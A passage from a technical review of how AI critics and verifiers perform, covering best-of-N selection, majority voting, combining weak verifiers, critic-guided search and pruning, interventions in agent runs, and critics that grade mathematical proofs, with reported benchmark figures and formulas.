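If 20% of attempts are correct (p = 0.2) and the critic has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, each attempt gains 0.18 on average from correct answers and loses 0.20 from wrong ones. The system should then make no attempts, even if they use no resources.

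In this simple model every attempt has the same prospects, so the system should either continue until something is accepted or never start. Stroebl and colleagues show why the best number is usually in between when problems differ. They describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with two kinds of task:

- 58% are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time;
- 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.

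The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first program fails, the task is probably hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good. If the harm is ten times the benefit, accepted programs would have to be correct 91% of the time to break even, so even the first attempt falls short.

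Stroebl and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the harm was set lower, the best limit was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama-3.1-70B, and they could not explain the difference.

### Submitting the highest score

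Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. The accuracy of the final answer then depends on how often the critic gives its highest scores to correct candidates. For example, two hypothetical critics might each score candidates high, middle or low.

| Score | Correct candidates, either critic | Wrong candidates, critic A | Wrong candidates, critic B |
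|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 2% | 15% |
| Middle | 60% | 28% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 70% |

If "high" and "middle" both count as acceptance, both critics have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, like the original critic in the first example. When the generator is right 20% of the time, candidates that critic A scores "high" are correct 79% of the time, compared with only 33% for critic B, because B gives "high" scores to many wrong candidates that look polished.

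Iyengar gives the success rate for this kind of selection. If R<sub>b</sub> is the probability that a candidate scores b or lower, and π<sub>b</sub> is the share of candidates scoring exactly b that are correct, then

$$\text{success} = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\pi_b$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the highest of the N scores is b. As N grows, some candidate almost always gets the top score, and the success rate approaches the precision at that score. Critic A reaches 43% with four candidates, 67% with sixteen and eventually 79%, far above the 43% ceiling for choosing an accepted candidate at random. Critic B peaks at 37% with six candidates and then declines towards 33%, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong one to get the top score.

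A critic's precision among its highest-scoring candidates is hard to measure because few candidates score that high. Iyengar tried to predict the results of selecting the top-scoring candidate from six attempts per problem, and a simple fitted curve did better than the formula. Replacing the observed spread of scores with a bell curve changed a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate.

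A critic's accuracy across a whole benchmark can also overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar used a critic that reads a proposed fix without running it and estimates the probability that the fix is correct. Across all issues, a randomly chosen correct fix scored higher than a wrong one 79% of the time. When both fixes were for the same issue, as they are when a critic selects an answer, the figure was 75%. Some of the critic's accuracy across issues came from giving higher scores to fixes for easy issues.

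This critic was more useful for picking the highest-scoring attempt than for filtering out attempts below a fixed score. With sixteen attempts per issue, picking the top score did 4.4 points better than the best of three fixed thresholds. With one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of issues the agent solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. These figures imply that the critic accepted about 77% of the correct fixes, and when it rejected one, there was no other attempt to use. Filtering a single attempt cannot raise the number of issues solved, but it may still be worthwhile if merging a broken fix would do serious harm.

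### Asking again

One way to reduce the noise in a critic's verdicts is to run it several times, or to run several critics, and take a majority vote. Voting makes each candidate more likely to get the verdict that most calls give it. This helps if most calls are right about most candidates, but it also makes a wrong candidate more likely to pass if most calls accept it.

Let T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> be the TPR and FPR of a majority of k calls. More calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when they multiply false acceptances by more than true ones:

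$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In one of Iyengar's invented cases, 60% of wrong candidates are each accepted by three calls in four, and the other 40% by one call in twenty. A single call has an FPR of 0.47, which rises to 0.60 as votes are added. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct candidates, voting cannot improve the TPR, and with a solve rate of 0.4 the ceiling falls from 0.56 to 0.50. If each correct candidate is instead accepted by six calls in ten, voting raises the TPR from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53 despite the higher FPR.

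Both patterns appear in real verdicts. Iyengar's paper is from October 2026, but its data are older. The candidates came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and eight open models of that period judged them, with each call going to one of the eight at random.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Increasing the number of judge calls per candidate from one to nine raised the true positive rate from 0.931 to 0.955 and the false positive rate from 0.507 to 0.534. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, and the extra calls did not meaningfully improve overall success, which changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

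On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges were more evenly split on wrong answers. Using nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with sixty-four. The gain forecast from the judges' average error rates was 10 points with sixty-four candidates, about twice the actual gain. The forecast was too high because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

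Asking the same judge several times adds little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Using different judges is better, but different models share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that votes from ten different judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent votes.

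The same limit applies when the critic writes tests instead of casting votes. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks in which selection relied on a false premise that also affected the critic's tests. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system passed over a correct program among 64 candidates. The rate did not improve on one benchmark and improved by at most about three points on the other.

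Adding a check whose errors differ from the critic's can help much more than adding another opinion. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had a small model turn each mathematical solution into code, ran the code, and discarded solutions whose calculations failed the check. A trained critic then scored the rest. With this filter, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model beat a single attempt by an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and a 1-billion-parameter critic selected solutions better than an 8-billion-parameter critic without the filter. The filter mainly lowers the FPR on arithmetic slips. It made results worse in geometry and on the hardest problems, and the critic cannot recover a correct solution that the filter discards.

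### The case for many weak critics

The strongest evidence that imperfect critics can come close to coverage is Weaver, a method first released in 2025. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open reward models and judges, none with specially trained weights for the task. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 candidates for each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average across the sets:

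- a single attempt was correct 68.4% of the time;
- a majority vote reached 72.2%;
- an equal-weight average of ten leading reward models reached 69.1%;
- Weaver reached 87.7%;
- coverage was 91.9%.

Weaver closed about 82% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, while an unweighted average of good critics closed almost none of it.

If critics err independently, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR. Three critics with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 that all accept a candidate turn odds of 1 to 4 into 27 to 4, which is a precision of 87%. If the three always gave the same verdict, precision would be 43%, the same as with one critic. Weaver weights each critic by its rates, so a reliable critic can outvote several poor ones.

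It estimates those rates almost without labelled answers. If two critics err independently, the share of candidates that both accept is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = \pi\,\text{TPR}_1\text{TPR}_2 + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_1\text{FPR}_2$$

where π is the share of candidates that are correct. With 33 critics there are 528 such pairs and only 66 unknown rates, so a program can search for the rates that best fit the observed agreement. It needs a few labelled questions to estimate π, and it has to assume that most critics are better than chance, because a set of good critics and its mirror image would agree equally often.

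Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added critic helped less than the last, which they attribute to biases that critics share on hard questions. Weaver's result also depends heavily on how the critics' scores are prepared. The method first turns every score into a yes or no and drops critics that give nearly every candidate the same verdict. Using a single threshold of 0.5 for all reward models lowered accuracy on GPQA from 72.7% to 52.0%, and keeping the uninformative critics had the same effect. The best rule for dropping critics differed between benchmarks, so someone without labelled answers might not have picked the best one.

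Iyengar took the candidates and combined scores that the Weaver team had published and submitted the top-scoring candidate for each question. On MATH-500, this candidate was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on N, compared with about 81% when the judges selected the answer. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge (46% to 49%) and no better than a random candidate.

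That seems inconsistent with the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report on what appear to be the same 646 questions. Neither paper explains the difference. Thresholds could plausibly explain it, since Weaver's own tests show that they can move the GPQA result by 20 points, but this is a guess. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a later method for combining critics without any labelled answers, points out another difficulty: a critic's strength can change from one question to the next.

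Coverage overstates what a good critic could achieve on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 28% of its GPQA attempts, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 100 attempts, its coverage was 95%, compared with 81% for the 70B model, whose answers varied less. Most of the 8B model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and a critic that looks for sound reasoning would be right to reject them.

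### What newer critics recover

Long tasks carried out by agents leave less room for lucky guesses, and the available results use more recent models. The share of the gap that a critic recovers is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after selection} - \text{accuracy of one attempt}}{\text{coverage} - \text{accuracy of one attempt}}$$

By this measure, Kwok and colleagues' critic recovered 38% of the gap on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that the same method scored 88.0% on a later version of Terminal-Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash judging its own attempts. At least one of the five attempts had succeeded on 86 of the 89 tasks (97%).

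*Blind Spots* (2026) gave several critics the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of a set of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, recovered 53% of the gap, while the small models recovered 28% to 31%. When other models generated the attempts, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% to 74%. The small models could often produce at least one successful attempt in 32, so selecting it had become a bigger obstacle for them than producing it.

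These shares cannot be compared directly with Weaver's 82%, because the tasks, the number of attempts and the strength of the generators all differ. They show that a good critic in 2026 still missed between a quarter and three quarters of the available gain when judging agents' work.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A better critic can improve the final answer even when paying for it leaves money for fewer candidates. Emadi works through a case with a budget of 12 units, where each candidate costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of being correct. A cheap critic costs 0.1 units per candidate and finds a correct candidate 65% of the time when there is one. A better critic costs 0.8 units per candidate and finds one 95% of the time. The budget covers ten candidates with the cheap critic and only six with the better one, but the system with the better critic still succeeds more often, 70% of the time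 compared with 58%.

This balance can reverse, so Iyengar proposes measuring it on a small set of problems with known answers, then using the success formula to choose the generator, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. On new problems, the best version of this method came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every test, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the competition problems, mostly because a small budget could not cover even one of its attempts. Making no extra judge calls was almost ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Making the maximum of nine calls per candidate was never the best choice on either.

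## What happens when a critic prunes unfinished solutions?

Best-of-N generates every candidate in full, including those that go wrong in the second line. If a critic could recognise a bad start, the system could drop that candidate early and use the saved computation on something better. This is called pruning, and it relies much more heavily on the critic than choosing among finished candidates does.

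### How a search uses its critic

The simplest method is beam search. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested, the system repeats three operations:

1. The generator writes several possible next steps for each partial solution.
2. The critic scores every extended solution.
3. The system keeps the best few and deletes the rest.

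A system with room for 16 partial solutions and a beam width of four keeps the four highest-scoring ones in each round and extends each in four ways, which makes 16 again. Once the remaining solutions are finished, the system selects one. The scores often come from a process reward model, which estimates either the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer or the correctness of each step.

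Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) is an early example of searching over partial solutions. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes it as exploring several lines of reasoning and backtracking from unpromising ones. Backtracking can in principle recover a wrongly pruned branch, but the system returns to that branch only if the critic's scores lead it back.

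### Why a cut is harsher than a final choice

When a critic prunes an unfinished solution, the generator never completes it, so nobody can later find the correct solution it might have led to. In best-of-N, the generator completes every candidate, so a second critic or a person could still find a correct solution that the first critic passed over.

The risk also grows with every cut. If a correct branch survives each of ten cuts with probability 0.95, it survives them all with probability

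$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Starting with four correct branches helps less when the critic's errors on them are correlated. If the errors were independent, at least one branch would survive with probability $1 - 0.40^4$, or about 97%. If the four were always kept or pruned together, the probability would still be 60%, as with a single branch. Branches in a beam often share most of their text because they descend from the same partial solution, so a critic that underrates an unusual but valid approach will probably underrate all four versions of it.

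The branches also compete to be kept. Joo and Klabjan analysed a critic whose scores contain random noise and found that having many wrong branches is itself a risk, because noise is likely to give one of them a high score. Suppose that, without noise, one valid branch would score two standard deviations of the noise above each of its rivals. With noise, it comes first 92% of the time against one wrong branch, but only 59% of the time against fifteen. Sampling more continuations therefore raises both the chance that a valid one exists and the chance that a wrong one outranks it. Keeping several branches instead of one helps, because several wrong branches must then outrank every valid one before the search loses them all.

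Early pruning is especially risky because critics judge early steps less reliably. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

### Search against best-of-N

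Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of repeated sampling with that of beam search guided by a process reward model, using generators built on Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. On grade-school problems, with one finished solution each, beam search's coverage was more than 20 points higher. By 16 solutions it was lower than that of repeated sampling, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower. On harder competition problems it was nearly 30 points lower.

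These comparisons matched the number of finished solutions, but the search generated roughly eight times as much text because it wrote eight continuations for every solution it kept at each step. This extra text makes its early lead less impressive and its later deficit worse. Search also fell further behind on hard problems, where it is supposed to be most useful. With DeepSeekMath and 32 solutions, it trailed by 12 points on the easiest competition problems and by 38 on the hardest.

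To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used a critic trained to predict eventual success. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the generator produced valid partial solutions at some step and the critic discarded all of them. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of 4 or 16 sampled continuations reached the right answer. Some of those continuations may have succeeded by luck, but the share is so large that pruning mistakes were almost certainly the main problem.

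Comparing methods by coverage favours repeated sampling, because a critic must still find the correct solution among the 32. Cinquin and colleagues instead compared final answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and a process reward model from the same family judged them. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the best beam search 71.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the search used considerably more tokens.

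Another method in the same study always extended the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it could return to a branch it had left. It averaged only 46%. Monte Carlo tree search can also return to earlier branches, but it completes partial solutions and judges each branch by the critic's scores for the completed versions. It reached 71.2%.

Joo and Klabjan came closer to comparing methods at equal compute by giving each method the same number of solutions in progress, 16 or 64. They used two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

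| Generator and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search with a similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

In 16 comparisons across four benchmarks, two generators and two budgets, best-of-N beat ordinary beam search nine times, lost five times and tied twice. Four of its five losses came with Phi-3.5-mini at the larger budget, so a larger budget does not always favor best-of-N.

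The last column is Joo and Klabjan's remedy for shared errors. It chooses which branches to keep by maximising

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}}$$

where both sums run over the branches kept, s<sub>i</sub> is the critic's score for branch i, k<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of two branches from 0 to 1 (and 1 for a branch with itself), and B sets how much to distrust the critic. Suppose B is 0.2 and there is room for two branches. Two nearly identical ones with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 have a total of 1.78 and a penalty of 0.40, which leaves 1.38. Replacing the second with an unrelated branch scored 0.80 lowers the total to 1.70 but the penalty to 0.28, which leaves 1.42. The search keeps the unrelated branch in case the critic has overrated the first approach.

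This version never scored below best-of-N in the 16 comparisons and added less than 1% to the running time. The results come from small generators and one small critic, so they don't show how much the penalty would help stronger models. But they suggest that part of the problem with pruning is that it keeps too many copies of one idea.

Some reports of large gains from search use a weaker baseline. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, cite gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, but these are measured against greedy decoding, which makes a single attempt. They recommend search mainly for tasks where the finished answer can be checked reliably, such as with unit tests.

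### How accurate must the critic be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, simulated critics of different accuracy. Each critic had access to the right answer and returned a program's true score with a chosen probability, and the opposite score otherwise. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for grade-school mathematics. One system reranked finished programs, and another used tree search to extend a program piece by piece, complete it, and score the completed versions.

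Reranking improved steadily as the critic became more accurate. Tree search did worse than reranking at accuracies up to 80%, then improved sharply and overtook it at about 90%. Even with a perfect critic, tree search had only a small lead on Spider, a set of database questions, solving 76.2% compared with 71.0% for reranking. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

With real critics of the time, tree search did not significantly outperform reranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo, when shown the results of running each query, could tell a correct query from a wrong one in 90.0% of Spider pairs. With that critic, tree search solved 66.0% of the questions and reranking solved 67.0%. With a fine-tuned CodeLlama, the best critic on Spider, tree search solved 67.5% and reranking solved 70.3%.

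The 90% threshold may not hold for other systems. The simulated errors were random, while a real critic tends to repeat its errors on similar programs. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and critics have improved a great deal since. Search should still need a more accurate critic than reranking does, because it uses the critic's judgments many times before it finishes.

### Stopping or correcting an agent

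An agent's run can last for hours, so stopping a bad one early can save more computation. The system can also start a fresh run, so wrongly stopping a good one does less harm than wrongly pruning a candidate in beam search. *FailFast–RestartSmart*, a method by Wang and colleagues, predicts whether a partial run will fail and restarts runs that look unpromising. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), it cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% when set to wrongly flag 5% of successful runs.

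A failure predictor can look accurate merely because it detects hard tasks, where a restart may not help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, with every method allowed the same number of attempts.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, directly tested what happens when a system acts on a critic's predictions. They trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, it assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. When the critic flagged a likely failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table gives success rates on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources.

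| Agent | No critic | Undo the action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

Warning the agent was never safer than undoing a step, even though the agent could ignore the warning. Nearly all the damage came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. After an early alarm, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

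Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of three rates. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, above the 82% threshold at which intervention starts to help. Intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The formula predicted a gain of 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 observed. Intervention helped overall because so few runs would have succeeded without it.

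A more accurate critic would not remove the problem entirely. If the system had undone actions only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, MiniMax-M2.1 would have reached 68%. With two uninterrupted attempts, and a correct one chosen whenever there was one, it would have reached 75%. Two attempts would also have done better for the other agents. Both figures assume a perfect critic, but they are a reason to prefer a second attempt to an interruption when the budget allows.

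### Comments that say what to do

A bare warning signals an error without identifying it. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to give larger coding agents more useful comments. Every five or ten steps, the critic names any serious error and suggests a direction, without giving commands or code. Both critics learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, and the 4-billion-parameter critic then trained further on pairs of better and worse critiques.

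On SWE-bench Verified, the best trained critic for each of six agents raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated because they use the better of two comment intervals for each agent, chosen on the same 500 issues. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, going from 21.6% to 37.6%. It submitted a fix in 36% of its runs without a critic and 83% with one, so much of the gain may have come from getting it to finish. The system also reminded agents to submit when they were running out of steps.

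An untrained critic can make results worse. GPT-OSS-120B resolved 20.4% of issues without a critic, 16.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 34.8% with the trained version. A good critic can also save money by shortening the run. With the 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next-80B resolved 25.2% of issues instead of 20.0%, and the average cost per issue, including the critic, fell from $0.08 to $0.03.

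Agents often follow specific advice very closely. When Gandhi and colleagues let the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, include code in its comments, agents resolved 32 of 50 issues, compared with 22 when it gave only general directions. But the critic was writing part of the solution itself. In 23 of the 50 cases, the agent copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the critic, compared with one case under general directions. When the critic offered several possible fixes without choosing among them, agents sometimes picked the wrong one.

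*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent coding agents with a system that puts more checks between the critic and the agent. The system reviews the run at regular intervals and after events such as repeated errors or the agent claiming to be finished. The critic doesn't have to comment, but if it finds a problem, it writes one note with the evidence, a correction, and a test for whether the problem is solved. A separate call to the critic model audits the note before the agent receives it, and another audit determines when to remove it.

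In one run, an agent kept searching a code base with an option that its search tool did not support. It had hidden the error messages, so it took eight empty results to mean that nothing matched. Opera's note explained why the results were empty and supplied a working command. The agent ran it, found the right file and eventually solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic.

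With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the average success rates over three runs were:

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

The audits accounted for about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE, so a strong critic's unfiltered comments were much less useful. On SWE-Bench Pro, the audits' effect was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Across four agents, the largest gain on any benchmark was 15 points, for the small Qwen3.5-9B, but that agent solved nothing on DeepSWE with or without the critic.

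With the notes, stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone than weaker agents did, but they also failed more often on tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right. An agent also cannot always ignore Opera, because a note delivered when the agent tries to finish replaces that attempt, so the agent has to continue.

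Advice is safer than pruning in that the run continues, so the agent can still reject a bad comment or recover from it. How much this helps depends on the agent, and MiniMax-M2.1 got almost no protection from it. Mei and colleagues compared Opera with other critics that comment on a single run, so it is unclear whether using the same computation to make a second attempt and choose between the two would help more.

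## How well do critics judge mathematical proofs?

A critic can check a numerical answer by working out the number for itself. A proof usually has no such answer, because the question already states the conclusion. The critic can judge only the argument, and one wrong step makes the proof invalid. A model that gets most steps right may therefore produce very few valid proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators marked over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps as correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

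Researchers sometimes avoid this difficulty by choosing problems that have a final answer as well as a proof. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) did this to discard wrong proofs before comparing the style of correct ones. GPT-OSS-120B compared each final answer with the known one, which is impossible for problems that ask only for a proof, and then looked for gaps in the argument. People settled its disagreements with GPT-5.4 on a sample of 200 solutions, and measured this way, its verdicts were 93.5% accurate.

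### Olympiad proofs, marked step by step

Pandit and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in October 2025. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them, and kept 200 solutions, totaling 1,860 steps, for experts to mark. They then gave the solutions to 23 general-purpose models and 6 process reward models to critique.

GPT-5 did best, with a balanced F1 of 85.8% on individual steps. Whole solutions matter more to someone choosing a proof. Here, a critic accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. The published scores are precise enough to calculate how many solutions each critic accepted.

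| Critic | Balanced F1 on steps | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6% | 37 | 32 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 41 | 126 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4% | 41 | 132 | 24% |

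GPT-5 accepted 6% of the flawed solutions, and these made up more than a fifth of everything it accepted because few of the solutions were correct. The weakest critics accepted nearly everything. The solutions that Llama-3.3-70B accepted were correct 24% of the time, compared with 21% for the whole set.

Models that had done well on easier tests scored much lower here. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0% at finding the first error on ProcessBench, where most problems have a single final answer, but scored 2.5% on the same task here. The best process reward model's score fell from 78.3% to 37.3%. A critic that guessed at random, with a TPR and TNR of 50%, would score 50%.

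The critics typically erred by accepting claims that the proof had only partly justified. In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number α as an integer m plus a remainder β and argued by cases. It covered the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3, but left out the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, marked the step as correct. Every statement in such a step may be true, so to find the gap a critic has to work out which cases the argument needs and check that none is missing.

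Critics judged proof steps more accurately when they reasoned more. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised balanced F1 on steps from 61.5% to 74.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 59.7% to 70.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by GPT-OSS-20B barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic has to work through a proof in order, so many rushed readings cannot replace one careful reading. Voting also cannot correct an error that most of the readings share, as Iyengar's experiments on final answers showed.

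The form of the question also mattered, but its effect varied by critic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5% to 62.8% when it was asked to mark every step instead of naming only the first faulty one, while Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. The strongest critics gained most from marking every step, perhaps because the format made them check each one closely.

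Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two generators. Part of the explanation must be that Gemini's errors were harder to see, because GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of them than of the other generators' errors. Gemini may also have a blind spot for its own mistakes.

### Checking a proof in pieces

A long proof requires a critic to keep track of definitions and earlier results over many pages. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tries to make each judgment smaller. The method has four steps, and the same general-purpose model can carry out all of them without special training:

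1. The model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises P, its conclusion c and an argument π that leads from one to the other, all in ordinary mathematical English.
2. A separate call checks each module. It sees the module, the definitions and assumptions that apply to it, and the statements of the results it uses, which it takes as proved.
3. Another call, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which are serious. It can dismiss typos and faults that only the rewriting introduced.
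4. The system repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

Circular dependencies between modules are not allowed. Without them, the whole proof is sound if each argument proves its conclusion from its premises.

The method caught an error in a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. Early on, the solution established that a certain set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. Many lines later, a lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof placed the exact statement of the early result beside the lemma, and the critic rejected the lemma.

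Requiring every run to accept has a very different effect from taking a majority vote. Suppose a subtle flaw is visible to the critic in only 30% of runs. In eight independent runs, at least one would find it with probability

$$1-0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

while a majority vote would usually overrule the runs that found it. The cost falls on correct proofs. If each run wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, the proof survives all eight with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Real runs share many of their errors, so both effects are weaker in practice.

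On the *Hard2Verify* solutions, GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the faulty steps when run eight times with the modular method. An ordinary prompt, also run eight times with an objection from any one run counting, caught about as many, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

More calls alone do not explain the improvement. When the critic judged each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view, it took six runs (about 56 calls per solution) to catch as many errors as a single ordinary call. Rewriting the proof helped even when one call judged the whole rewritten version. Without the calibrator, the system counted every objection to a module as a real error and did worse than the ordinary prompt.

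Research papers were much harder to check. The same researchers collected 100 mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later disclosed a mistake in a particular lemma or theorem, for a total of 109 known errors. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors, though the modular method missed fewer. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the exact rate of false alarms is unknown. The test also counts an error as found if the critic names the right lemma or theorem, even if its reason is wrong.

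A smaller test also checked critics' reasons, using referees' reports. The proofs came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute unpublished problems from their own research and experts referee AI systems' solutions. Of the 16 proofs, 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total. In a single run, GPT-5.5 with the modular method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right, compared with 54% and 76% with an ordinary prompt. The modular method found about three more errors. The test included only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it probably left out the hardest cases to judge.

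### Giving partial marks

Olympiad graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a critic has to judge how serious an error is as well as whether the proof is correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct reference solutions and planted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points, such as a missing justification or a theorem used where it does not apply.

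They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

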